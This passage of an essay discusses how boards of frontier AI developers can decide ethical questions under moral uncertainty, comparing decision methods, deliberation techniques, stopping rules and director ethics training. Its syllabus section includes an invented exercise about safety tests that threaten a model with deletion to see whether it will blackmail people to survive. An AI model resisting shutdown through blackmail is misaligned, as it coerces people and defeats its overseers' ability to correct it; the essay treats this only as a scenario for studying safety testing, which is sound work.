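AI companies are already making these decisions. By November 2026, Anthropic had restricted a model because of what its users could do with it. It had also banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, a rule the blogger Zvi quotes in *Arguments About AI Consciousness Remain Highly Motivated and At Best Overconfident*. The company could defend the ban without believing that Claude feels anything, since rude conversations might also spoil its training data, but before extending the ban, the directors would need to know which reason they were relying on. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told The Irish Times (*‘I apologised to Claude’*, 2026) that urging people to be kind to chatbots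 is "bonkers", but he thinks it sensible to consider the legal consequences of conscious AI. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's prospectus are a governance issue, not an ordinary technology risk.

The objection does apply to some questions. A board doesn't need a theory of consciousness, and it can ignore whether an AI system might one day own property. It can sensibly limit itself to questions where a different answer would change a decision the company has to make in the next year or so. These include how much risk is acceptable at every major launch, but almost never the exact number of people who will live in the next million years.

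The other complaint is that grand questions draw attention away from people AI is hurting now. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the AI labs' fears a "distraction". Zvi quotes a critic, Josh Albrecht, who says model welfare directly competes with the suffering of real humans and animals. There is plenty of present harm to attend to. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic concedes in its own filing that the effects of regular use on mental health are "not yet fully understood" and that risks to children may be especially acute.

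The best evidence on whether existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms concerns the public, not directors. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential threats worried more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. But a board has a fixed number of hours, so discussing model welfare could still take time from discussing suicidal teenagers.

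Some philosophical questions concern present-day products. A chatbot that comforts many teenagers and makes a few of them much worse poses the same problem as the medicine model, because some people are harmed for other people's benefit without having agreed to it. A board that has thought clearly about risk without consent will be better prepared to decide what to do about the chatbot. The next product probably draws more of the board's attention away from such harms than philosophical questions do. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic said publicly in September 2026 that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week had gone to safety work of any kind.

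## How a board can decide when its directors disagree about ethics

Directors who have heard the arguments on a philosophical question will often still disagree when they have to vote. Philosophers have worked out several methods for choosing when nobody knows which moral view is right, and psychologists have tested ways to make a group argue properly before it chooses. A board needs both, because a method for combining moral opinions is of little use if most directors haven't shared theirs.

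### Uncertainty and disagreement

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is right, rather than about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a government considering a carbon tax. Its members know for certain that the tax would make people alive now poorer and people in the future better off by a larger amount. They still don't know whether to impose it, because they don't know how much weight to give to future people, and another forecast wouldn't help them decide that.

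Moral disagreement differs from moral uncertainty. On a board of ten, five directors might be sure of one ethical view, three of a second and two of a third. On another board, all ten might be unsure, each giving the three views 50%, 30% and 20% of her confidence. Philosophers designed the methods below for the second board. The first can use them too if its directors accept that colleagues as thoughtful and well informed as themselves might be right. A director who is completely certain won't accept that, and the others can only outvote her or bargain with her.

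The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that moral uncertainty excuses no one. In her view, a person who does wrong because of a false moral belief cares too little about whatever makes the act wrong. MacAskill and colleagues answer that someone who has studied the facts and arguments and still can't tell what is right has done all that anyone can expect. That seems correct. A board also can't follow the instruction to do what is right while its members disagree about what that is.

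The medicine-design model in the earlier example could also help someone build a virus. The board can publish it as a file anyone may download (full release), let a few dozen vetted laboratories use it on the company's servers (limited release), or hold it back for a year (delay). The directors are unsure which of three ethical views is right. On View A, what matters is the benefit to people alive now. On View B, avoiding catastrophe comes first. On View C, nobody may impose a serious risk on people who haven't agreed to it. The directors score each option as a believer in each view would, giving better options higher scores, and they agree on how likely each view is to be right.

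| Option | View A, present benefit (50%) | View B, avoid catastrophe (30%) | View C, no risk without consent (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Limited release | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Delay | 0 | 5 | 6 |

### Following the likeliest view

The simplest method, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to find the view most likely to be right and do what it recommends. View A has the highest probability and ranks full release first, so the board publishes the model. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already live this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly. A board that uses this method also never has to compare scores from different columns.

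But a board that follows its likeliest view ignores how much is at stake. Full release scores only 3 points higher than limited release on View A, but 22 points lower on View B. The result also depends on how the directors count views. Suppose they split View A into two theories, one on which people benefit from being happy and another on which they benefit from getting what they want, and give each 25%. Both theories still favour full release, and the model hasn't changed, but View B is now the likeliest single view, at 30%, so the board has to delay.

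The directors could avoid the counting problem by choosing the option most likely to be best, counting every view under which it ranks first. Full release then has a 50% chance of being best. Delay also has 50%, because it ranks first under both View B and View C. Limited release has no chance, although it is the only option that scores above zero under every view.

Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of the likeliest-view method in 2014, but Gustafsson now rejects it because of what happens when someone follows it over time. Imagine a board that is evenly divided between two views and expects a new argument to move it to 60–40 in one direction or the other. It will then choose between an option that scores 5 on the newly favoured view and 1 on the other, and a compromise that scores 4 on both. Suppose one of the views is correct. The new argument has a 60% chance of favouring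 it, so a board that always follows the leading view has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while a board that always compromises scores 4. The figures are the same if the other view is correct. The directors can therefore know in advance, without settling which view is right, that always following the leading view is the worse policy.

### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues defend a method that takes account of both the probability of each view and the size of what is at stake on it. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons in favour of an option according to a particular view, and "credence" for a person's degree of belief that the view is right. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, multiply its score on each view by the credence in that view and add up the results:

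EC(option) = p₁ × CW₁(option) + p₂ × CW₂(option) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(option)

Here p₁ is the credence in the first view and CW₁ is the option's score on that view. The board chooses the option with the highest total:

- Full release: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−5) = −2
- Limited release: 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.9
- Delay: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.7

Limited release comes out ahead even though no view ranks it first, so the directors are choosing an option they know isn't the best. MacAskill and colleagues defend this kind of choice with the case of Susan, who doesn't know whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Two of her options are right if she guesses correctly and extremely wrong if she doesn't, while the third is slightly wrong either way. They think a conscientious person would choose the third, just as a sensible investor accepts a lower return to avoid ruin.

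Their main argument for the formula is that people already handle factual uncertainty this way, and moral uncertainty is often hard to distinguish from it. Someone wondering whether to eat chicken may be unsure whether a chicken counts as a person, without knowing whether her doubt concerns the bird's mind or the meaning of "person". It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat it. A director who is unsure whether an AI model can be wronged is in much the same position.

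### What happens if one view has ten times more at stake

Suppose a director who leans towards View B says that the table understates how bad a catastrophe would be, and that all of View B's scores should be ten times larger, at −200 for full release, 20 for limited release and 50 for delay. The expected scores become −56, 10.3 and 16.2, so the board delays. The directors have changed how much View B's points count relative to the other views' points, but not their minds about the facts or about which view is most likely. Any multiplier above about 3.4 is enough to change the decision.

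The most serious objection to the method is that there may be no common scale for comparing moral theories. As Gustafsson points out, moral theories typically don't include a way to compare their evaluations with those of other theories, so any choice of scale looks arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people do make such comparisons and can test them, like other moral claims, by asking what they imply in particular cases.

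The reply works for some pairs of views, such as Views A and B, which both count deaths. If View A's 10 points for full release stand for 200 lives saved, one point is worth 20 lives, and View B's −20 stands for 400 expected deaths. The score should be −200 only if a believer in View B would put the expected loss at 4,000 deaths. That estimate depends partly on a forecast and partly on how much future people count, and the board can discuss each separately. View C is harder to fit in because its objection is that nobody asked the people at risk, and a number of deaths doesn't express that. The directors could ask themselves how many lives a drug trial would have to save before they would run it on people without their consent. Their answers will be rough, and some directors will refuse to answer.

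Another reply is to rescale each view's scores so that they have the same variance across the options. Limited release then wins with 0.43, against −0.18 for full release and −0.24 for delay. Multiplying View B's scores by ten makes no difference, because the rescaling cancels it. But this method treats the stakes as equal on a view where the launch hardly matters and on one where it could be a disaster. Gustafsson also shows that rescaling by variance leads to the same kind of trouble over time as following the most likely view.

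Under this method, a view that almost nobody believes can also determine the decision. If the credence in View B falls to 1%, View A's rises to 79%, and View B's scores are 200 times larger than in the table, delay again beats limited release, by 11.2 to 10.3. The problem is worse if a view treats an act as infinitely wrong, as a strict believer in View C might treat imposing any risk without consent. Any credence in that view, however small, then rules out both kinds of release. If the directors also give some credence to a view on which withholding a medicine is infinitely wrong, the expected scores are undefined and the formula gives no answer.

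MacAskill and colleagues respond that ordinary decision theory has the same problem, since anyone who gives some credence to an infinitely good heaven would have to arrange her life around reaching it. They admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. They also suggest treating absolute prohibitions as only ranking options, not measuring how much worse one is than another. The comparison with decision theory shows that the problem isn't peculiar to ethics, but it doesn't help a board decide. Directors should be suspicious of any argument that would still outweigh the others if its probability were a hundredth of what its supporters claim.

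Nobody can tell a credence of 30% from one of 25%, but false precision is a smaller problem than it looks. MacAskill and colleagues say that their argument doesn't depend on the exact values, and directors can check whether their own decision does. If the credence in View C stays at 20% and Views A and B share the other 80%, then with the scores in the table, limited release wins whenever the credence in View B is between about 2.4% and 52%. Directors therefore don't need to settle whether it should be 15% or 45%. If View B's scores are ten times larger, delay wins once the credence in View B passes about 14%. In this example the exchange rate between the views matters far more than the credences, so it deserves most of the discussion.

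### A parliament of views

Bostrom (2009) outlined a different approach, which he was developing with Toby Ord and which he called a kind of metaphor. The person deciding imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest rules for it:

1. Each view receives its delegates. In the example, View A has 50, View B has 30 and View C has 20.
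2. The delegates bargain. They may trade votes on one question for votes on another, propose new options or agree on a compromise.
3. They vote in the belief that a lottery will follow, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.
4. The option with the most votes wins, and no lottery takes place.

Delegates who believe a lottery will decide the outcome have a reason to bargain even if they hold a large majority, because every vote against them would raise the chance of an outcome they dislike. If the delegates in the example make no deal, 50 vote for full release and 50 for delay. By their own scores, View A's delegates can then expect 5 points, View B's −7.5 and View C's 0.5. They would get 7, 2 and 4 from limited release, so all of them gain by agreeing to it. If View B's scores are ten times larger, its delegates can expect −75 without a deal and 20 with one,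 so they still agree. The parliament chooses limited release in both cases because larger scores don't give View B more than its 30 delegates.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) expresses the idea mathematically, using the theory of bargaining between people. For each view, the board takes the amount by which an option improves on what would happen without a deal, and raises it to the power of the credence in that view. It then multiplies the results and chooses the option with the highest product. In the example, only limited release improves on the lottery for all three views. Making View B's scores ten times larger multiplies every eligible option's product by the same factor, so it can't change their ranking.

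The result depends heavily on what happens without a deal. If the company holds the model back until the board agrees, View B's delegates get 5 points by refusing every offer and View C's get 6, so they have no reason to accept limited release. If management may launch unless the board objects, View A's delegates get 10 points by refusing, so they are the ones who won't compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that it isn't obvious what imaginary delegates would fall back on. On a real board the fallback is usually clear, because a rule determines whether a launch goes ahead after a tied vote. Directors should know that rule before the debate begins, since it determines which of them have a reason to compromise.

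The parliament has other weaknesses. If three views of similar size rank the options in different orders, one majority can prefer limited release to delay, another delay to full release, and a third full release to limited release. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. They also admit that a parliament which takes decisions one at a time may choose a series of options that every view considers worse than another available series. Their voting rule works only because the imaginary delegates never find out that the lottery isn't real, and real directors would soon find out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, though they don't think the matter is clear-cut.

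When the board has money to distribute, it can sometimes divide it. A company with a $100 million research fund could give $50 million to projects that View A favours, $30 million to View B's and $20 million to View C's. Philanthropists already seem to distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, according to *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025). But many choices can't be divided. Someone who is 10% confident that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others must either push him or not. Division can also be wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn between a view that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she funds a fertility charity and a contraception charity equally, the effects cancel out, whereas mosquito nets would have done some good on both views.

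This suggests that a board can best use bargaining to look for options nobody has yet proposed. Management's original proposal may not have included limited release. A director who asks what the holders of View B would accept in return for an earlier launch might learn that they would settle for a smaller group of laboratories and an outside test of the filters. The expected scores are more useful for finding out which disagreement affects the decision. Neither method should replace the vote, because the directors remain responsible for the scores they put in.

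### Getting real disagreement into the room

If seven directors take their opinions from the chief executive, the table of scores will repeat one person's opinions seven times. The easiest precaution is for each director to write down her scores and reasons before anyone speaks, and for the chair to circulate them all at once. The chief executive should speak late. A director who still disagrees after the vote should be able to record her reasons in the minutes, so that later directors can see which objections the board heard and whether they proved correct.

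Recording everything people say in a meeting can discourage disagreement. Members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings existed and would become public after a delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman in discussion. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), found signs of better preparation as well as more conformity among inexperienced members. A board can keep some of the benefit of a record by including the final positions and the reasons for them but not the discussion. In an ordinary corporation, a purely moral reason in the minutes can also help a plaintiff.

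When no director disagrees, the chair can appoint someone to argue the other side. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan tested this in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), with 120 business students working in small groups on a company's strategy. Some groups used devil's advocacy, in which half of the members proposed a plan and the other half attacked it. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which the second half also had to build a rival plan from opposite assumptions. The rest talked until they reached a consensus. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of both kinds of arguing group above those of the consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decision and keener to work together again, which matters for a board that has to meet for years. In 1989 Schweiger, Sandberg and Paula Rechner repeated the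 comparison with experienced managers. The arguing groups again made better decisions, and their meetings got shorter with practice.

An appointed opponent, however, is a poor substitute for someone who sincerely disagrees. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion the group didn't know, one known to disagree with her assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Groups that faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than any of the others, even those whose devil's advocate was known to believe what she was saying, perhaps because people find it easier to discount an argument when somebody has been told to make it. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate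 led people to think of more reasons for the opinion they already held.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey reached a similar conclusion in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), with participants who were more like directors. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, while in others one member favoured a different option. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. When the groups requested further information, they tended to ask for material that supported the option they favoured, but real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

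Dissent can help a group reach the right decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In a 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to make a hiring decision. Each member had different pieces of the evidence, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. Groups hardly ever found the best candidate when all their members initially preferred the same wrong one. They found the best candidate significantly more often when their members initially preferred different wrong ones, mainly because they discussed the evidence more thoroughly.

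These experiments all used problems that researchers could score, such as a hiring decision with a correct answer or a business plan that experts could rate. None of them shows that dissent improves a group's moral judgments, which nobody knows how to score. It seems reasonable to expect some benefit, since boards often get moral questions wrong by missing a fact or never hearing from the people affected, and dissent helps with both. If a director sincerely opposes a launch, the chair should give her time and access to staff rather than appoint someone else as the critic. An appointed critic is worth having when the board is unanimous, as long as a different person takes the role each time.

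### Imagining the failure in advance

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts decide, described the premortem in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before a team commits to a plan, its leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly and to write down why. People with doubts can then voice them without seeming disloyal, because the leader has asked everyone to explain the failure.

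Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 on 178 students, who assessed a university's plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Students who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in the usual way or listed its pros and cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than people thought, as is probably the case with most product launches. Because the researchers measured confidence, the experiment doesn't show that a premortem leads to better decisions.

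To use a premortem for ethical questions, a board has to change it slightly. If the directors imagine that the medicine model has helped to start an epidemic, they will mostly list engineering problems. They should also imagine that every forecast came true and the filters worked as well as the engineers promised, but the company is ashamed of the launch five years later. The reasons they then write down will be moral ones. For example, a director might write that the people who bore the risk lived in countries where the medicines were never on sale.

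### Stopping rules and choices that can be undone

Directors who have approved a launch find it harder to stop than directors who haven't. Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive who invests research money in one of a company's two divisions. They later learned how that division had done and received another $20 million to split between the two. Students whose own choice had gone badly gave that division about $13.1 million of the new money on average, compared with about $9.4 million from students who had inherited the same bad choice.

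Before a launch, the board can decide what would make it stop. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several ways to reduce this kind of overcommitment, and setting minimum targets in advance was among those that worked. For the medicine model, the rule might be that if outside testers get past the virus filters twice in one month, the company suspends access within a day, and only a two-thirds vote of the directors can restore it. The board also has to specify who judges the tests, because a team that will miss its sales target if the model goes offline shouldn't decide whether a test counts. The board can still repeal the rule under pressure, but this will be harder if repeal requires more votes than the launch did and the directors have to write down what has changed.

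A stopping rule works only if the company can still withdraw the model. It can cut off laboratories that use the model on its servers, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The table leaves this difference out. Suppose the directors could find out in six months which view is right, and ignore what happens in the meantime. They would then move to full release under View A and score 10, or to delay under View B or View C and score 5 or 6 respectively. The expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.7, compared with 4.9 for limited release with no chance to change course. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth up to 2.8 points, all of which the board gives up if it publishes the file. The real value is lower, because six months of argument won't settle the ethical disagreement, though it may settle some of the facts on which the directors' scores depend.

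Delay also keeps the choice open, and so does a limited release if the company really could withdraw the model. Withdrawal could be difficult because hospitals may come to depend on the model within months and the sales staff will have made promises. Before they vote, the directors should ask management how it would withdraw the model and what that would cost. They should also ask which effects of waiting would be permanent. If the company launches next year instead, some of the patients whom the new medicines would have saved will have died by then.

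## What directors need to know, and whether training supplies it

A director who votes on the medicine model has to know the main arguments, such as the objection to imposing a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. She also has to judge which arguments matter most in this case and be willing to vote that way when the chief executive and the sales staff want something else. The philosopher Julia Driver makes a similar distinction in *Moral Expertise* (2013) between expertise in moral analysis, judgment and practice. Someone can be good at one of these and poor at the others.

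Training can supply most of the knowledge directors need, since a busy person can read the main arguments about risk, future people and moral status in a few evenings. Judgment is harder to teach because students of ethics get so little feedback. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) found that less than an hour of training made forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate in tournaments held over four years. Those forecasters could eventually check their predictions against events, but a director has no such way to learn that she gave too little weight to future people. A company that wants good moral judgment on its board will probably do better to recruit people who already have it.

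Willingness to act depends heavily on circumstances. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk. Each passed a man on the way who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. About 63% of the students who thought they were early offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped. A board can easily apply the finding by discussing the moral questions weeks before the launch date. It can also pay directors in ways that don't reward them for approving a launch.

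### What courses and guides for directors teach

Few boards teach their directors much about AI. EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026), from an American nonprofit, cites a Deloitte survey in which 66% of respondents said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI. In another survey, only 18% of directors said their boards had an established plan for AI education. According to NACD Directorship's *Intelligent Approaches to AI* (2019), eight in ten directors thought the ethical questions raised by AI belonged to the board, but only 45% felt fully prepared to deal with them.

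The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) and Carnegie Mellon University run one of the main American courses, the *Effective AI Oversight for Directors Certificate Program*. It takes 22 hours online, costs between $3,995 and $4,995, and ends with an exam. Most of its ten modules cover data, infrastructure, strategy and security. The program covers ethics mainly under "Responsible AI Governance", which teaches directors to oversee AI with "accountability, transparency, and fairness". No module title mentions the long-run future or the moral status of AI systems.

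The association's guides take a similar approach. NACD and Data & Trust Alliance's *AI and Board Governance* (2023) covers bias, privacy, misuse and models that nobody can explain, and advises boards to keep AI in line with the company's documented values. Box (2024), in *How to Build the Board's AI Competency*, lists "ethical AI practices" among six things directors should be competent in, but describes this mostly as making sure governance frameworks are in place. Such advice makes sense for a bank that buys a chatbot and needs to know whether it is consistent with the bank's existing values, but it doesn't help directors who have to decide what "the benefit of humanity" means.

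EqualAI's playbook has four steps: find out where the company uses AI, assign responsibility for it, adopt protocols and educate people. The recommended protocols include a policy that defines acceptable levels of risk, but the playbook offers no method for setting those levels. None of the four steps deals with future generations or moral status. On a podcast from the law firm WilmerHale, EqualAI's president, Miriam Vogel, said AI belongs on a board's agenda because of legal risk, brand reputation and fiduciary oversight.

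The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) gives ethical judgment more attention. *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), which it produced with the Human Technology Institute, warns boards that the law on AI is still unclear and that they may face questions beyond compliance, including "We can, but should we?" To help them answer, it refers them to *Ethics in the Boardroom*, a general guide to ethical decisions that the AICD wrote with The Ethics Centre. One of the twelve modules in the World Economic Forum's toolkit, *Empowering AI Leadership* (2020), covers ethics, but it is mostly about choosing principles for a company's AI and getting staff to follow them. The main chapters of KPMG and INSEAD's *AI Governance Principles for Boards* (2026) cover strategy, security, the workforce, trustworthy AI and the board's own work.

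Most of this material is for companies that use AI, which far outnumber those that build frontier models, so it understandably does not cover human extinction. But a director of a frontier developer could probably earn the NACD certificate without studying any argument about how much risk to humanity is acceptable.

The guides do contain a good teaching method. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) describes a company that trained its directors with a simulated lawsuit over discrimination by an AI system. The directors worked out the risks, decided how to respond, and studied how other companies had responded. The exercise exposed gaps in the board's procedures. A similar simulation could deal with a moral question.

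### Whether ethics teaching works

Researchers have evaluated many ethics courses, mostly by giving written tests to students and scientists. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (2009), Ethan Waples and colleagues combined the results of 25 business ethics programmes and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, which means the typical trained student scored higher than about 61% of untrained ones. Alison Antes and colleagues (2009) found a somewhat larger effect, 0.42, across 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences. Logan Watts and colleagues reviewed 66 studies with about 10,000 participants in *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (2017), and concluded that science ethics courses had improved considerably over the previous decade.

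An older review, *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985), is more useful for planning a course for directors. Andre Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma combined 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test. The test presents a dilemma, asks which considerations matter most, and gives higher scores to people who choose general principles over self-interest or convention. Adults aged 24 and over gained more than younger people, though the researchers warned that other differences between the programmes might explain this. Discussing dilemmas worked slightly better than other methods, and courses shorter than three weeks tended to have no effect. But a director could raise her score just by learning which reasons sound principled.

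Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer measured behaviour instead, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article and attended a 50-minute discussion, with the option of watching a related video. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among those who studied meat, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat beforehand and 45% did afterwards. Among those who studied charity, the figure stayed at 52%.

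That is roughly one meat purchase in seven, a large effect for a single class. A 2021 follow-up by the same researchers found a similar fall, from 51% to 42%, though they had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class. Half of the students in that study also saw a film showing factory farms. The film had no detectable effect on their opinions, but it may have increased the fall in meat purchases. If so, directors may need to meet the people who would bear a risk as well as read about them.

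These students had an easy choice, because the campus restaurants sold other food and nobody was pressing them to buy meat. A director who votes against a launch may anger her colleagues and lose her seat. The experiments therefore show that moral arguments can change behaviour when the change is easy, which is more than many sceptics expected, but they offer little reassurance about how a board would act.

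The behavior of ethics professors is a test of what far more study can do. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. About 60% of the ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, a difference that could be due to chance. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the eight issues studied, which included voting, giving to charity and answering students' emails.

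Their judgments aren't especially stable either. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) compared 324 professional philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities. Participants read pairs of dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley, in one case by switching it onto a track where it will kill one man, and in the other by pushing a man in front of it. The order shouldn't affect anyone's verdict, but it affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also changed which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a second study (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect, even among philosophers who claimed expertise on that issue.

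Directors will never know as much moral philosophy as these professors, so a short course is unlikely to make their judgments steadier than the professors' were. But the professors answered questionnaires alone, and a board can spend weeks on a decision and check its own conclusions. Nobody appears to have tested whether ethics training changes how directors vote. The evidence from students and professors is enough to justify spending ten hours of a director's time on training, but not to treat her as qualified afterwards.

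### A syllabus and a sample exercise

A course for the board of a frontier developer could have five two-hour sessions spread over two months. That is less than half the length of the NACD certificate but well over three weeks, and Schlaefli and colleagues found that courses shorter than three weeks had little effect.

| Question | Reading | Decision to practise on |
|---|---|---|
| What risk may a company impose on people who haven't agreed to it? | Nozick, Frick | Launching the medicine model |
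| How much do future people count? | Greaves and MacAskill, Thorstad | Delaying a launch for a year |
| Can anyone wrong an AI system? | *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Nagel | Running a safety test that may distress a model |
| How much power may one company hold? | Pettit, Bostrom | Choosing who may use a model like Mythos |
| What should a divided board do? | MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord; Gustafsson | Scoring three options for a release |

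For the session on AI systems, the directors could work through an invented case. Engineers want to run two million conversations that threaten the company's newest model with deletion, to find out whether it will blackmail people to survive. They expect the results to help them cut the chance of a serious incident after launch from 3% to 2%. A smaller test, with 20,000 conversations, would cut it to 2.5%. The company's welfare researcher puts the chance that the model can suffer at 1%. The exercise takes about 90 minutes:

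1. Before the meeting, each director reads the case and writes down a vote and a reason. Half of them get a version that begins with the safety benefit, and half get one that begins with the possible suffering.
2. The chair shows the votes for each version. With eight directors, a difference could easily be chance, but it gives them a reason to ask whether the order influenced them.
3. A director who favours the larger test argues for the smaller one until someone who prefers the smaller one agrees that she has put the case fairly. Then they swap.
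4. The facilitator changes one fact at a time. The chance of suffering rises to 20%, or the subjects are mice instead of a model, or the public will never find out. Each director says whether her vote changes and why.
5. Management announces that a customer will sign a $500 million contract if the larger test is finished by Friday. The directors vote again.

If every threatening conversation would hurt a model capable of suffering, a director can multiply the figures to find that the larger test adds 19,800 expected episodes of distress. It also reduces the chance of an incident by another half a percentage point. She then has to judge whether the lower risk justifies the added distress, which she can't settle by arithmetic. Directors who change their votes after the news about the contract should have to explain aloud what the money had to do with the model's suffering. They may have a good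 answer, such as what the company would do with the money.

### Should directors defer to ethicists?

If a course can't give directors good moral judgment, perhaps they should borrow somebody else's. The argument for doing so runs:

1. Some people judge ethical questions better than most directors do.
2. Directors can identify those people.
3. It is permissible to act on another person's moral judgment without grasping the reasons for it, which is called moral deference.
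4. So directors should defer to ethicists.

In *Moral Experts* (1972), Singer argued that someone who understands moral concepts, can spot a bad inference and has plenty of time to gather facts and think should reach sound moral conclusions more often than someone without those advantages. David Archard disagrees in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011). He points out that philosophers test their theories against ordinary moral convictions. A theory that allowed people to torture children for fun would fail because everyone already knows that this is wrong. If the theories get their authority from common sense, which directors also have, knowing the theories doesn't give a philosopher special authority.

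Archard's argument is strongest on familiar questions. A director doesn't need an ethicist to tell her not to hide a known danger from customers. On unfamiliar questions, common sense is less helpful and often inconsistent. The same person may accept a 1 in a million risk to everyone alive but be horrified by 8,000 expected deaths, though the first implies the second. Someone trained to notice such conflicts has an advantage, but the experiments on order effects suggest that the training helps more with analysing arguments than with reaching verdicts. Singer is probably right that philosophers can improve a board's reasoning, but that doesn't make them the best people to decide the case.

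The weakest premise is that directors can identify the better judges. Directors can check a forecaster's record against events, but Sarah McGrath argues in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008) that there is no comparable independent check on moral judgments. A director who chooses the ethicist whose past verdicts seem right to her is relying on the judgment she wanted to replace. Credentials don't solve this, because qualified people disagree, and a chief executive who wants to launch can usually find a respectable ethicist who approves. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, about 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, 32% towards deontology, which stresses duties and rights, and 37% towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character.

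David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), suggests a partial solution. His example is a man who tends to support wars at first and regret it later, and whose friend has better judgment about them. The man can tell that his friend is reliable from the cases where he later came to agree. A board could similarly record an adviser's verdicts and check two years later how often the directors had come to agree with them. This would take years, and directors might change their minds for bad reasons, such as having got used to a product that makes money.

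Alison Hills questions whether people should defer at all, even to someone reliable. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but stops eating it because a trustworthy friend tells her it is wrong. Eleanor may know it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Hills thinks moral understanding includes being able to explain the reasons in one's own words and apply them to new cases. She also thinks an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for those reasons.

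Enoch replies that a mistake harms other people. Suppose a director gets 70% of such questions right and her adviser gets 80% right. If she follows her own judgment on 100 decisions, she will make ten more mistakes than if she had deferred. Enoch accepts that deference can involve a loss, but he denies that she may put others at greater risk to avoid it.

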